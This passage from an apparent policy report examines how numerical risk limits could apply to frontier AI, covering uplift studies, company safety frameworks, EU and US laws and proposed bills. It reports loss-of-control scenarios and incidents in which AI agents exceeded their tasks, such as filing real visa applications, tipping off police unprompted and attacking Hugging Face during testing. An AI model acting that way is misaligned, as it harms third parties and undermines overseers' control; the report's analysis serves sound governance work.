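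The human estimates were also so skewed that the average was higher than at least three-quarters of them. A few very high answers largely determined the expected damage, as in the hospital example.

In two scenarios, spying by states and ransomware against large companies, the estimated risk fell when attackers used the AI systems of 2025. The simulated experts thought that unreliable tools might get in the way of skilled attackers. But the fall also came partly from the arithmetic. For quantities, the researchers calculated the average of each range as

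average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

Suppose the number of gangs without AI is most likely 10 but could be anything from 1 to 40, which gives an average of 13.5. If a simulated expert also thinks 10 is most likely with AI, but gives a range of 8 to 12, the average falls to 10. The estimated risk drops by about a quarter although the best guess has not changed. Murray and colleagues report that the simulated experts often gave ranges that were too narrow.

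The calculation also assumes that criminals can use all of an AI system's capabilities despite its safeguards, and that defenders do not improve. Both assumptions raise the risk estimate. But experts find it hard to imagine the rare attacks that cause enormous damage, and leaving these out lowers the estimate. The nine scenarios also cover only part of cybercrime, so their sum is not the total risk that a developer would need to compare with a limit.

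The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions and think the comparisons between scenarios are more useful. They published their inputs so that specialists could find exactly where they disagree. A ratio of risk with AI to risk without it is usually more reliable than either figure, because an error in the number of gangs affects both. But nobody can compare a ratio with an absolute limit, as with Gryphon's study of altered viruses.

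### Measuring uplift in a laboratory

For some stages, researchers can measure uplift directly by randomly assigning people to attempt a task with or without AI and comparing their success rates. In a trial published in 2026, 153 novices attempted biological work in a laboratory. The success rate was 5.2 percent among those who had help from mid-2025 AI models and 6.6 percent among those who did not have that help.

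If the two groups were about equal in size, these percentages mean 4 successes in one and 5 in the other. With so few successes, the 95 percent range for AI's effect is wide, from cutting the success rate to about a fifth of its level without AI to nearly tripling it. Because the risk estimate multiplies its inputs, tripling the chance of success would triple the expected harm from that scenario. The researchers would have needed about 430 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 5 to 10 percent.

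The trial is still better evidence than an expert's guess about the same people and models, because it rules out a very large uplift. It does not cover newer models or trained biologists. It also measures only one stage of a process that includes deciding to attack, obtaining materials and releasing a pathogen.

The Forecasting Research Institute has instead used expert elicitation, collecting predictions from specialists and skilled forecasters, to study epidemics that AI might help someone cause. Elicitation can cover the whole chain of events and future models. But deliberate epidemics are so rare that nobody will soon learn whether these forecasts were right, whereas a forecast of next year's ransomware attacks can be checked against the actual count.

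Murray and colleagues would ideally measure uplift directly in trials, but these are expensive and sometimes impossible. For example, researchers can't recruit a state's best hackers and assign half of them to work without AI. Trials could still improve elicitation by showing which experts' estimates to trust, if the experts predicted each trial's outcome before it started.

### From a tolerance to a test

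A developer can't check in daily work whether a model causes less damage a year than a set limit. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes translating this limit, which it calls a risk tolerance, into two things a developer can measure.

A key risk indicator is a measurable sign of danger, such as a model's score on hacking tasks. A key control indicator measures the strength of the safeguards, for example by how many times a month users get round a model's refusals or how well the developer protects the model from theft. A model that reaches a certain score must have safeguards of at least a certain strength. If the developer cannot provide them, it has to pause development.

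The risk estimate connects the two indicators. In the hospital example, AI adds about $41 million a year to the expected damage. Suppose a regulator allows it to add $10 million, and that the damage falls in proportion to the share of misuse that the safeguards prevent. Then

share of misuse that may get through = 10 ÷ 41 ≈ 25 percent

The safeguards have to stop about three-quarters of the misuse, or 95 percent if the added damage is five times the estimate. Uncertainty in the estimate therefore makes it uncertain how strong the safeguards must be.

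A developer also has to measure the share of attackers who get past a safeguard, because one that blocks most requests may still be far too weak against people who keep trying. If a safeguard blocks 95 percent of individual attempts to misuse a model, an attacker who makes 50 independent attempts still has a 92 percent chance of getting through at least once.

In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, a model that scores 60 percent on Cybench needs a specified level of protection against theft to keep the yearly chance of it causing $500 million in damage below 1 percent. They note that such links are still difficult to establish. Rapid development makes this harder. According to Murray and colleagues, the leading models solved about 20 percent of Cybench when that example appeared in February 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55 to 60 percent by October. A team that began a Delphi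 study in the spring would have had only a few months to set the required safeguards before a model reached the threshold.

For harms that are hard to measure in dollars or deaths, Campos and colleagues would accept a tolerance that describes an event in words and limits its probability. They suggest, for example, at most a 10 percent chance a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. This avoids estimating the size of the harm, but people then have to agree on what counts as damage and whether the model enabled it.

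### When the AI system is the actor

The formula for misuse starts with the number of people who want to cause harm. In a loss-of-control scenario, an AI system acts against its developer's wishes and the developer cannot stop it. An analyst could adapt the formula like this:

expected harm per year = opportunities × chance that the system tries × chance that safeguards fail × harm

Developers can count some opportunities, such as tasks in which a system has access to other computers. They can also test safeguards by having specialists try to defeat them.

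The chance that the system tries is much harder to estimate. As Touzet and colleagues explain, developers produce a model by adjusting billions of numbers to fit data, so they have no design from which to predict how it will behave in a new situation. Observing the model in a laboratory is unlikely to settle the question.

For misuse, analysts can start with the crimes people already commit without AI and estimate how AI would change them. They cannot do this for loss of control, because the risk without AI is zero. Murray and colleagues describe a similar problem with entirely new kinds of cyberattack, which they say would need a different method.

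A developer who can't estimate the probability that a system will try to escape control can assume that it always will, just as the FAA requires manufacturers to assume that flight controls will jam. The developer then has to estimate only how reliable the safeguards are and how much harm would follow if they failed, which gives an upper bound on the risk. But keeping that bound low requires extremely reliable safeguards. Such reliability is hard to show by testing, and a future system might be more capable than the specialists who play its part in the tests.

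Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they reviewed combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against certain unacceptable events. They want research on AI systems that engineers can prove are safe, because nobody can give such guarantees for current models. Loss of control can also happen during training, as Campos and colleagues point out, so a developer would need a risk estimate before it had a finished model to test.

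### What a defensible limit needs

A regulator who wanted to enforce a numerical limit would need five kinds of evidence. Misuse and loss of control are at different stages.

| Evidence | Misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed scenarios | Detailed examples for cyberattacks, but no agreed full list | Broad descriptions, but no agreed chain of steps |
| Measured inputs | Crime records, hacking tests and an early laboratory trial, but little data on failed attacks | Tests of abilities and safeguards, but no reliable measure of whether a system would try |
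| Calibrated experts | Structured estimates that researchers could partly check against crime data and trials | Estimates with few outcomes to check them against |
| Independent replication | Reviews of finished estimates, but no standard practice of building them separately | No accepted first estimate to replicate |
| Small enough uncertainty | Not yet, even for common crimes | Not yet, and with no agreed way to measure it |

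Agreement on scenarios may be hard to reach while the technology keeps changing. Ziosi and colleagues report that frontier AI lacks a stable scientific consensus for this reason, and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. A limit on total risk is of little use if a developer can meet it by leaving a scenario out of the estimate.

Replication would take fairly little work compared with the other items. In the cyber project, an expert reviewed each finished set of estimates for the case without AI, and seeing those numbers could have biased the reviewer towards them. Murray and colleagues suggest having several experts build their own versions first. If two teams used the same public data and their ransomware estimates differed by a factor of ten, a regulator would learn of uncertainty that each team's own range might not show.

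Even a very uncertain estimate can show whether a model complies if it is far enough from the limit. In the hospital example, the top of the 90 percent range is about 5.5 times the central estimate. If a regulator required the top of the range to be below the limit of $100 million, a model with a central estimate of $18 million or less would pass. A model with a central estimate above $550 million would clearly fail, because even the bottom of its range would exceed the limit. Between these two figures, the regulator could not tell from the calculation whether the model complied. Many weak models would pass easily, but the most capable ones, which are the reason for having a limit, are more likely to fall in between. The experts' estimates are also least certain for these models.

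## What AI rules contain in place of a risk number

The main AI rules in force in December 2026 set no number for the acceptable chance of a disaster. Their numbers cover computing operations, revenue, casualties, dollars and the days a company has to report an accident. Legislators have put figures on how much harm counts as a catastrophe, which is c in the formula for expected harm. For the frequency, f, they have used words such as "material" or left the choice to the company that built the model.

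### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

The sixteen companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 promised to publish their risk thresholds before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. The commitments contained no figures, so each company had to choose its own.

Most AI rules set levels of capability instead of a risk number. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* already included this idea, listing "responsible capability scaling" first among nine practices for AI companies. A company that follows this practice decides in advance which precautions it will need as its models become more capable. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls its capability thresholds "critical capability levels", and its second version added a separate part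 on deceptive alignment, in which a model hides goals that its developer did not intend. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and listed capability thresholds first among the elements they share.

Elon Musk's company xAI probably came closest to a numerical risk limit. One of the "risk acceptance criteria" in its August 2025 Risk Management Framework was that a model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 requests for restricted information, such as help with a biological weapon. A developer can easily measure this failure rate on a test. But a model that meets the criterion, like the safeguard that blocks 95 percent of attempts, gives little protection against someone who keeps trying. The criterion also doesn't account for how many people would try or how much damage an answer would do.

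A company that writes its own framework can also change which risks it covers. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four risks and graded it from low to critical, according to *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, Future of Being Human's comparison of four companies' safety documents. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion because it did not fit a framework about severe harm, which the company now defined as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In May 2026 much of the subject returned as "harmful manipulation" in a document OpenAI wrote to satisfy new laws in California and Europe. The comparison found little evidence that the risk itself had suddenly grown in the meantime.

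Anthropic changed what happens when a model reaches a threshold. Since 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed the company to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced much of the policy with published safety roadmaps and regular risk reports. That month, Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

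A serious argument for this change is that the total risk may go up if a careful company stops and a careless one takes its place. But a threshold that a company may cross when a rival is close behind is not what regulators mean by a limit. For example, a nuclear operator can't run its reactor above a legal limit just because a utility in the next state does.

OpenAI's recent practice depends on case-by-case judgement. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November 2026, describes safety reviews that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use and then to the public. The reviewers ask whether the combined protections are "sufficient for the model's capabilities and access". OpenAI has started to use safety cases, the documented arguments that nuclear operators also write, and says it has held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time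 to meet its standards. The reviews can evidently stop a release, but an outsider would need to know what OpenAI counts as sufficient to predict the next decision.

OpenAI announced that same week that staff from four outside organisations would become "embedded assessors". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports complaints from safety researchers that the assessors have narrow access and that some can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such evaluations and that it expects to deepen access over time. More access would help the assessors find weaknesses, but they would still have to persuade OpenAI that the risk left by a weakness is too high, and they have no agreed criterion to cite.

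### The European Code

The EU's AI Act defines risk as regulators usually do, as a combination of probability and severity. A voluntary Code of Practice describes how developers of the most advanced general-purpose models can meet their duties under the Act. Independent experts drafted its safety and security chapter over about nine months and published it on 10 July 2025.

The Code comes closer than any other AI rule to the way older industries handle risk. A company that signs it has to identify the severe risks from its model, estimate the probability and severity of each, compare the results with its written acceptance criteria, and go ahead only if the risks are acceptable. It must also leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and changes after release. The Code includes every step at which a nuclear regulator would expect a figure, but the company may use words instead. It can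 report its estimate as a grade such as "moderate", as a square on a grid of likelihood and impact, or as a range of probabilities and euros.

The acceptance criteria normally take the form of "systemic risk tiers". The company must define these tiers by what a model can do, though it may add risk estimates. The tiers must be measurable, and there must be at least one that the current model has not reached. This last condition is a sensible way to keep a framework up to date, but when a model reaches the top tier, the company has to add a new one when it already knows how the model performed. Koessler and colleagues warned against this order of events.

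METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a compliant document might look like for an imaginary developer. It draws mainly on the Code, includes blank sections for a company to complete, and is free for anyone to copy.

Most of the leading developers have signed, as Future of Being Human notes. Signing is voluntary, but the duties in the Act are binding. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce them. It can demand documents, test a model, order a company to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These duties became enforceable a little over two years after the Seoul promises.

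It is less clear what the Commission would do with a company whose criteria are too lax. The Code requires criteria to be appropriate, so officials could object that a tier is set too high. But without a published level of risk that applies to everyone, they would be arguing about that company's judgement. A few such disputes might produce a working standard, as the Environmental Protection Agency's past decisions did for benzene.

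The Act also leaves a gap before release. The lawyer Huijts argues that it generally does not cover research models that a company uses only internally, or tests that a company runs before putting a model on the market. OpenAI's most serious incident of 2026, the July attack on the AI company Hugging Face, involved agents that OpenAI was still testing, so a limit on the risk from products would not have covered it.

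### A tolerance for each organisation

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework defines risk tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear risk in pursuit of its objectives, but states that it does not prescribe a level of tolerance. NIST says tolerance depends on the use, the law and the organisation, and will change over time. Where no guidelines exist, it says organisations should define a reasonable tolerance themselves.

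This is sensible for most of what the framework covers. A film-recommendation system and a tool that reads X-rays should not have the same error limit, and NIST has no power to license either of them. It works badly for catastrophes, because the organisation that sets the tolerance is then not the one that bears the risk. NIST added that development should stop where "catastrophic risks are present". Read literally, this would stop any system with the slightest chance of causing a catastrophe, so a company that follows the framework has to decide for itself how large the chance must be before the risk counts as present.

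### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California was the first state to pass a law on catastrophic risk from advanced AI. The governor signed Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and puts the heaviest duties on those with revenue above $500 million a year. These companies must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents, and explain the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk.

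The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm has to come from a single incident of a certain kind, such as help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control.

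In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the British regulator HSE proposed that an accident killing 50 or more people at a single large industrial site should count as intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. California's legislators chose the same number of people but included serious injuries as well as deaths, and they described the risk as "material" instead of giving a frequency. If ten AI companies each posed a 1 in 5,000 yearly risk of such an event, one would happen about once in 500 years. The word "material" doesn't make clear whether California would accept that.

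The definition counts only harm from a single incident, so it leaves out damage that accumulates over many. In the hospital example, criminal gangs carried out about ten successful attacks a year with the help of AI, and each cost $5 million. If AI helped a hundred times as many gangs, the damage would exceed $5 billion a year, but each attack would still cost far less than $1 billion. Expected yearly harm, which misuse analysts calculate, could therefore grow very large without meeting the legal definition of catastrophic risk. Legislators may have intended this, since ordinary criminal law already covers such attacks, but a developer that estimates only the risk defined in the statute would miss most of the harm in the example.

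California's definition sets a much lower threshold than the one OpenAI chose in April 2025. An accident that killed 500 people and cost $50 billion would count as a catastrophe under California's definition, but both the deaths and the damage would fall below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm. A company's statement that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe therefore means something different under each definition.

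The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited large developers from deploying a model that would create "an unreasonable risk" of death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or of at least $1 billion in damage. Under that prohibition, the state's courts would eventually have had to decide how much risk was unreasonable. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law in December on condition of amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the law close to California's. The amended law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will produce public documents but probably won't lead courts to rule on how much risk is acceptable.

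*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists bills in Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts alongside these two, and says a consensus is emerging around published safety frameworks. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) say California's law inspired the Illinois framework. They argue that early rules may lock in the wrong policy while late ones leave people exposed, and they defend California's approach as a way to deal with both problems. The law lets companies design their own risk management, requires them to disclose the evidence for it, and gives government a way to check. The evidence can then inform later rules.

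Incident reports could help regulators set a risk limit. American reactor operators and airlines had to report failures for years before anyone could calculate good failure rates, and AI analysts lack this kind of data. How useful the reports are will depend on details that California is still settling, such as which incidents companies must report. A count of incidents is also of limited use without a count of how often the models were used.

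Many legislators want audits next. California and dozens of countries are interested in mandatory audits, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), but lawmakers are still learning what an evaluator does. An auditor can check whether a company followed its framework and whether its tests were sound, but can't settle what a vague threshold means.

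### An accord and several bills

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord at the White House. It is voluntary and focuses on measures such as internal and external auditors who assess safety, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself, but the accord does not rule out later regulation.

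Two weeks earlier, a coalition of advocacy groups had asked for the opposite. In a letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and its co-signatories called for binding government safety standards and for independent auditors to evaluate models. They argued that companies could not be trusted to write the rules for their own products. They said who should set the standards but did not propose any, and a government agency would face the same gaps in evidence as a company.

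Some people in the industry do give probabilities. AP recalls that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at 1 in 4. He gave no period for this estimate and did not offer it as an acceptable level. Spread evenly over 50 years, it would be roughly 1 in 170 a year, about 60 times HSE's upper limit on the risk of death to one person near a plant, and the harm he had in mind was far larger than one death. The comparison is crude, but it shows why both the company and the government would find it hard to adopt a conventional limit and then publish an honest estimate beside it.

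Congress has produced several drafts since the summer. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft that would block state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, 2026). American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* describes it as a national baseline of transparency and accountability. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill whose text is dated 22 July, would let the government stop companies from deploying dangerous models, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.

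Senators have discussed a different approach, in which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) calls this a "duty of care". It resembles the British duty to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, but without HSE's numerical upper limit. Under a duty of care alone, a developer who has taken every reasonable step meets the standard, however dangerous the model still is.

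An older Senate bill would start with measurement. Senator Josh Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would have the energy secretary set up a programme to evaluate advanced AI.

Senator Bernie Sanders wants to limit AI capability itself. His plan would suspend advanced development until a new federal department had written safety requirements, and would permanently ban "superintelligence", meaning AI that exceeds human abilities in most functions or could threaten humanity. Once a system met that definition, regulators would not need to estimate its risk, because it would be banned anyway. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* points out that regulators would have to determine when improvements across many abilities had gone too far. They would also have to estimate risk to judge which systems "could threaten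 humanity".

Several of these proposals depend on methods that do not yet exist. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, examined OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework in June and concluded that its most important requirements have this problem, including evaluations of severe risk, comparable reports and third-party audits. Some of the duties the blueprint lists cannot begin until others are finished. The same objection applies to any law that requires companies to measure a risk before there is an agreed way to measure it.

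British Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs he wanted world leaders to agree on AI safeguards at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists the four safeguards as human control, openness about risks, independent assessment and public benefit. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed technical standards for other governments to discuss. An agreement in Manchester would come three and a half years after the Seoul summit.

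### Anthropic's draft bill

The most detailed proposal for when a government should stop a model comes from Anthropic, a company it would regulate. Anthropic (2026) published the proposal in June as a policy framework for governments, and by October its staff were showing lawmakers a draft bill based on the framework.

The June framework would apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. Every six months they would publish a report on the risks of biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research. The report would have to assess the risk that remains after safeguards and give enough public reasoning for a reader to reach a similar conclusion about its size. An independent evaluator would review the report and state any disagreement. A government agency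 could seek fines or a ban on new models if the company or the evaluator found a "significant risk of catastrophic harm".

Whether a model could be sold would therefore depend on how its evaluator interprets "significant". Four evaluators could all estimate that a model has a 1 in 200 yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, yet disagree about whether that risk is significant, if two of them set the threshold at 1 in 1,000 and the other two at 1 in 100. A company that could choose among them would pick one with the higher threshold. Anthropic anticipates that companies will shop around, and suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign highly rated ones at random. Random assignment would stop companies from choosing, but the result would still depend on which evaluator they were assigned.

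Anthropic also suggests that the agency should not act on its own assessment of risk, as one safeguard against officials punishing a company for unrelated reasons. If Congress accepted this, private evaluators would in practice decide how much risk the public has to tolerate. In every regulatory system described above, from British nuclear stations to benzene tanks, a public body made that decision, even when it used industry's calculations.

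The October draft uses harm figures very close to California's. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, relaying a Politico story of 16 October, reports that the government could block a model only if it posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The cause would have to be a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. An evaluator who found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, the only part of the government that could ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model.

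"Imminent" appears to set a higher bar than "significant" did in June, because it adds a question of timing. A model with a steady 2 percent yearly chance of causing a catastrophe has about a 1 in 600 chance of causing one in any given month. A judge who asked what was likely to happen soon might let the model keep running, despite its 18 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within ten years. A biological attack may also take a long time to prepare after the model has helped. The requirement suits an emergency, such as a model already spreading between computers, better than it suits a persistent risk.

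Anthropic suspended access to two of its models in June 2026 because of American export controls and restored it on 1 July, according to The News International. That suspension is the background to the company's restriction on other agencies. Anthropic has an obvious interest in replacing such orders with a court procedure, but so does anyone who wants these decisions to follow a known standard.

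Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers had done, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act. That seems fair. The draft would at least require a judge to decide whether a particular risk was too high, and presumably to give reasons. No American AI law does that now.

### Hazard levels in six months

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned proposal that circulated in November, would take the job of classifying models away from companies. NIST, the Department of Energy's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would jointly define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards for each. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test them against real incidents and publish them within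 six months. Federal examiners based inside the companies would check compliance.

The proposal draws on biosafety levels for laboratories, which come from the same tradition as the Asilomar tiers, and on the Department of Energy's scheme for nuclear facilities. The nuclear scheme sorts facilities largely by how much radioactive material they hold and how far away an accident could do harm. Inspectors can weigh a facility's plutonium, but the nearest equivalent for an AI model is a set of test scores, which can change when a user connects the model to new tools.

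Six months would be fast for a first edition, but it is plausible if the agencies treat it as a draft. NIH took sixteen months to turn the Asilomar ranking into guidelines, and the standards for the EU's AI Act have taken far longer. However, the agencies could begin with the capability thresholds that a dozen companies have already written, and a ranking requires less evidence than a probability.

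The test against real incidents is the most useful part of the plan. Officials could check which level the models involved in the Hugging Face attack would have been assigned beforehand, and whether that level's safeguards would have stopped the attack. As in the NRC's trial of its safety goals, the result could depend on how officials apply the levels. Few serious AI incidents are available for the test, and none as large as those the top level is meant to prevent.

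### Where each rule stands

The four dates in the history of a risk number, from first publication to routine use, can also be used to trace the history of AI rules, though these rules mostly contain definitions or procedures instead of numbers.

A numerical limit on AI risk has barely been proposed. Buhl et al. and Campos et al. gave figures only as examples to explain a method, whereas Farmer meant his curve for reactors as a criterion that designers could use. If only figures intended for use count as proposals, the timeline for AI has not started.

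| Rule or proposal | What it contains in place of an acceptable probability | Who chooses | Stage reached by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | Each organisation's own tolerance | The organisation | Adopted January 2023, voluntary |
| Seoul commitments | Thresholds for "intolerable" risk | Each company | Adopted May 2024, voluntary |
| Company frameworks | Mostly capability thresholds | Each company | In routine use, with frequent revisions |
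| EU Code of Practice | Risk tiers and written acceptance criteria | Each company, under the Commission's supervision | Published July 2025; the Act's duties enforceable since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | "Material" risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | Legislature for the harm, company for the thresholds | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Published frameworks, close to California's model | Legislature and company | Adopted December 2025, in force from January 2027 |
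| White House accord | Internal and external auditors | Companies and their auditors | Adopted September 2026, voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act | Government power to stop dangerous models | Congress | Officially proposed July 2026 |
| Anthropic's draft bill | "Imminent" risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | Evaluators, the Commerce Department and a judge | Reported October 2026, no official proposal |
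| November hazard-level plan | Official hazard levels with matching safeguards | Federal agencies | Published, no official proposal |
| Numerical limit on AI risk | Illustrative figures only | Researchers | First figures from 2024, as examples |

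## What slows and what speeds the work for AI

Setting a numerical limit on AI risk takes two kinds of work. Someone has to write the rule, which means choosing a number and getting an authorized body to adopt it. Someone also has to gather the evidence a regulator needs to compare a model with that number. If writing the rule takes three years, gathering the evidence takes ten, and both start at once, regulators can use the limit after ten years, and halving the writing time would save nothing. If the writing has to wait for the evidence, the total is 13 years, and halving the writing time would save a year and a half. Most things that slow or speed AI regulation mainly affect either the writing or the evidence.

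### Models change before studies finish

The NRC adopted its safety goals seven years after its advisers asked for them, and American reactors still worked in much the same way at the end. AI models change far more quickly. METR measures this with a "time horizon", the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that a model completes half the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) puts the doubling time at roughly four months. Seven years would contain

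84 months ÷ 4 months = 21 doublings

and 21 doublings multiply the horizon by 2²¹, or about 2 million.

The calculation shows that evidence about any particular model would be badly out of date long before a process like the NRC's ended, but it shouldn't be read as a forecast. If models could do 16-hour tasks when the process began, they would be doing 34-million-hour tasks by its end. Such a task is nearly 17,000 years of full-time work, so no one could time a person doing it. METR already considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. An analyst also can't tell from a longer horizon how much the risk has grown, because that depends on attackers and safeguards too.

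Single studies also fall behind new models. At that pace, if a study takes six months to run and six to publish, the newest models when it appears can do tasks eight times as long as the models it tested could. The laboratory trial with 153 novices tested models from mid-2025 and was published in 2026.

But fast change delays the evidence much more than the limit itself, which need not go out of date. A limit of a 1 in a million chance per year of killing someone means the same thing for every model. Researchers can also tie their estimates to a test score instead of a named model, as Murray and colleagues did, so that some of the work still applies after the next release.

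### No complete list of accidents

Engineers in older industries find hazards by comparing a system with what its designers intended. In a hazard and operability study, one of the methods Ziosi and colleagues describe, engineers apply guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less" to each part of a plant. For a cooling pipe, they ask what happens with no flow, too much flow or too little. A general-purpose model has no comparable design intent for most of what people ask it to do, and its parts interact in ways that make a method built for bounded systems harder to apply.

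Two of Anthropic's incidents in 2026 show how hard it is to list possible incidents in advance. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there. The Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that another model, which had to invent and perform example tasks on random webpages, told the Philadelphia police that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Neither incident did much harm, but an analyst would probably not have thought to list either one.

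Even a complete list of harms would leave the problem of how to add them up. Cyberattacks cost money, weapons kill people, and manipulation may erode trust. Ziosi and colleagues found little work on how to combine such harms, or on whether one unacceptable risk should make a whole model unacceptable. Risk managers in other fields sometimes accept an increase in one risk if they reduce another by at least as much. The two are simple to compare when both are measured in deaths per year, but much harder when one is deaths and the other is discrimination.

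But no industry had a complete list. The British aviation regulators assumed a hundred failure conditions without counting them, and the NRC left out sabotage. A regulator can also define a class of events by what an agent does, without predicting the details. The visa applications and the police tip both belong to the class of actions an agent takes without being told to. An open-ended list makes a limit on total risk very hard to apply, but it is a weaker objection to a limit on one class.

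### Developers hold the data

In November 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the European Commission had received incident reports from AI companies but still lacked an overall picture. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that officials had learned of some cases from the press. Virkkunen also said the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

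Even the number of incidents is uncertain by orders of magnitude. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of a security company counts roughly 30 accounts that four developers disclosed between July and October, and thinks the real number is probably above 80. According to Grande (2026), in *Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing*, California's attorney general alleges at least 80 at OpenAI alone, in addition to the attack on Hugging Face. Dempsey, in *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*, cites an account that puts the number in the tens of thousands. The counts presumably use different definitions, since an "incident" can be anything from an odd query to a break-in.

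Outsiders also do not know how many times the agents ran. Eighty incidents in a million runs would be a thousand times the rate of eighty in a billion.

This obstacle is more legal than technical. Reactor operators and aircraft manufacturers also hold the data on their own equipment, and their regulators made them hand it over. The Commission can do the same under the AI Act, but this takes time. It asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information in October and sent more questions on 6 November. In early December it was still assessing the replies.

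### Added risk compared with what?

Companies often report how much risk a model adds, but they measure it against different baselines. Ziosi and colleagues found that these included human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's previous model and competitors' models. A regulator cannot compare results that use different baselines without redoing the analysis.

A baseline that moves can also hide growth in the total. If a company may release any model that adds no more than 10 percent to the risk of its predecessor, then after 20 releases, each at the maximum, the risk is

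1.1²⁰ ≈ 6.7 times the original

although every release passed. With the first model as a fixed baseline, the company would have reached its allowance after one release. Comparing with competitors' models has the same effect, except that the companies take turns.

There is a reasonable case for looking at added risk, because withholding a model may prevent very little harm if an equally capable one is already on the market. European transport regulators use a similar comparison when they require a new system to be, overall, at least as safe as existing ones. The Concorde standard also used this comparison, but it converted the old crash rate into a figure that stayed the same when aircraft changed. AI developers have not agreed on any such figure, or on a date at which to fix one.

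### What 166 experts thought

The most detailed evidence on expert opinion comes from *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Oxford, the OECD and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a think tank. They invited 379 people, and 166 took part in September and October 2024. About 70 percent of those invited belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts, and the rest were AI researchers outside it. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

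| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence the setting of thresholds | 1.54 |
| Companies may play down risks to stay below a threshold | 1.44 |
| There should be a level above which risk is unacceptable | 1.25 |
| The lack of reliable ways to estimate risk is a problem | 1.23 |
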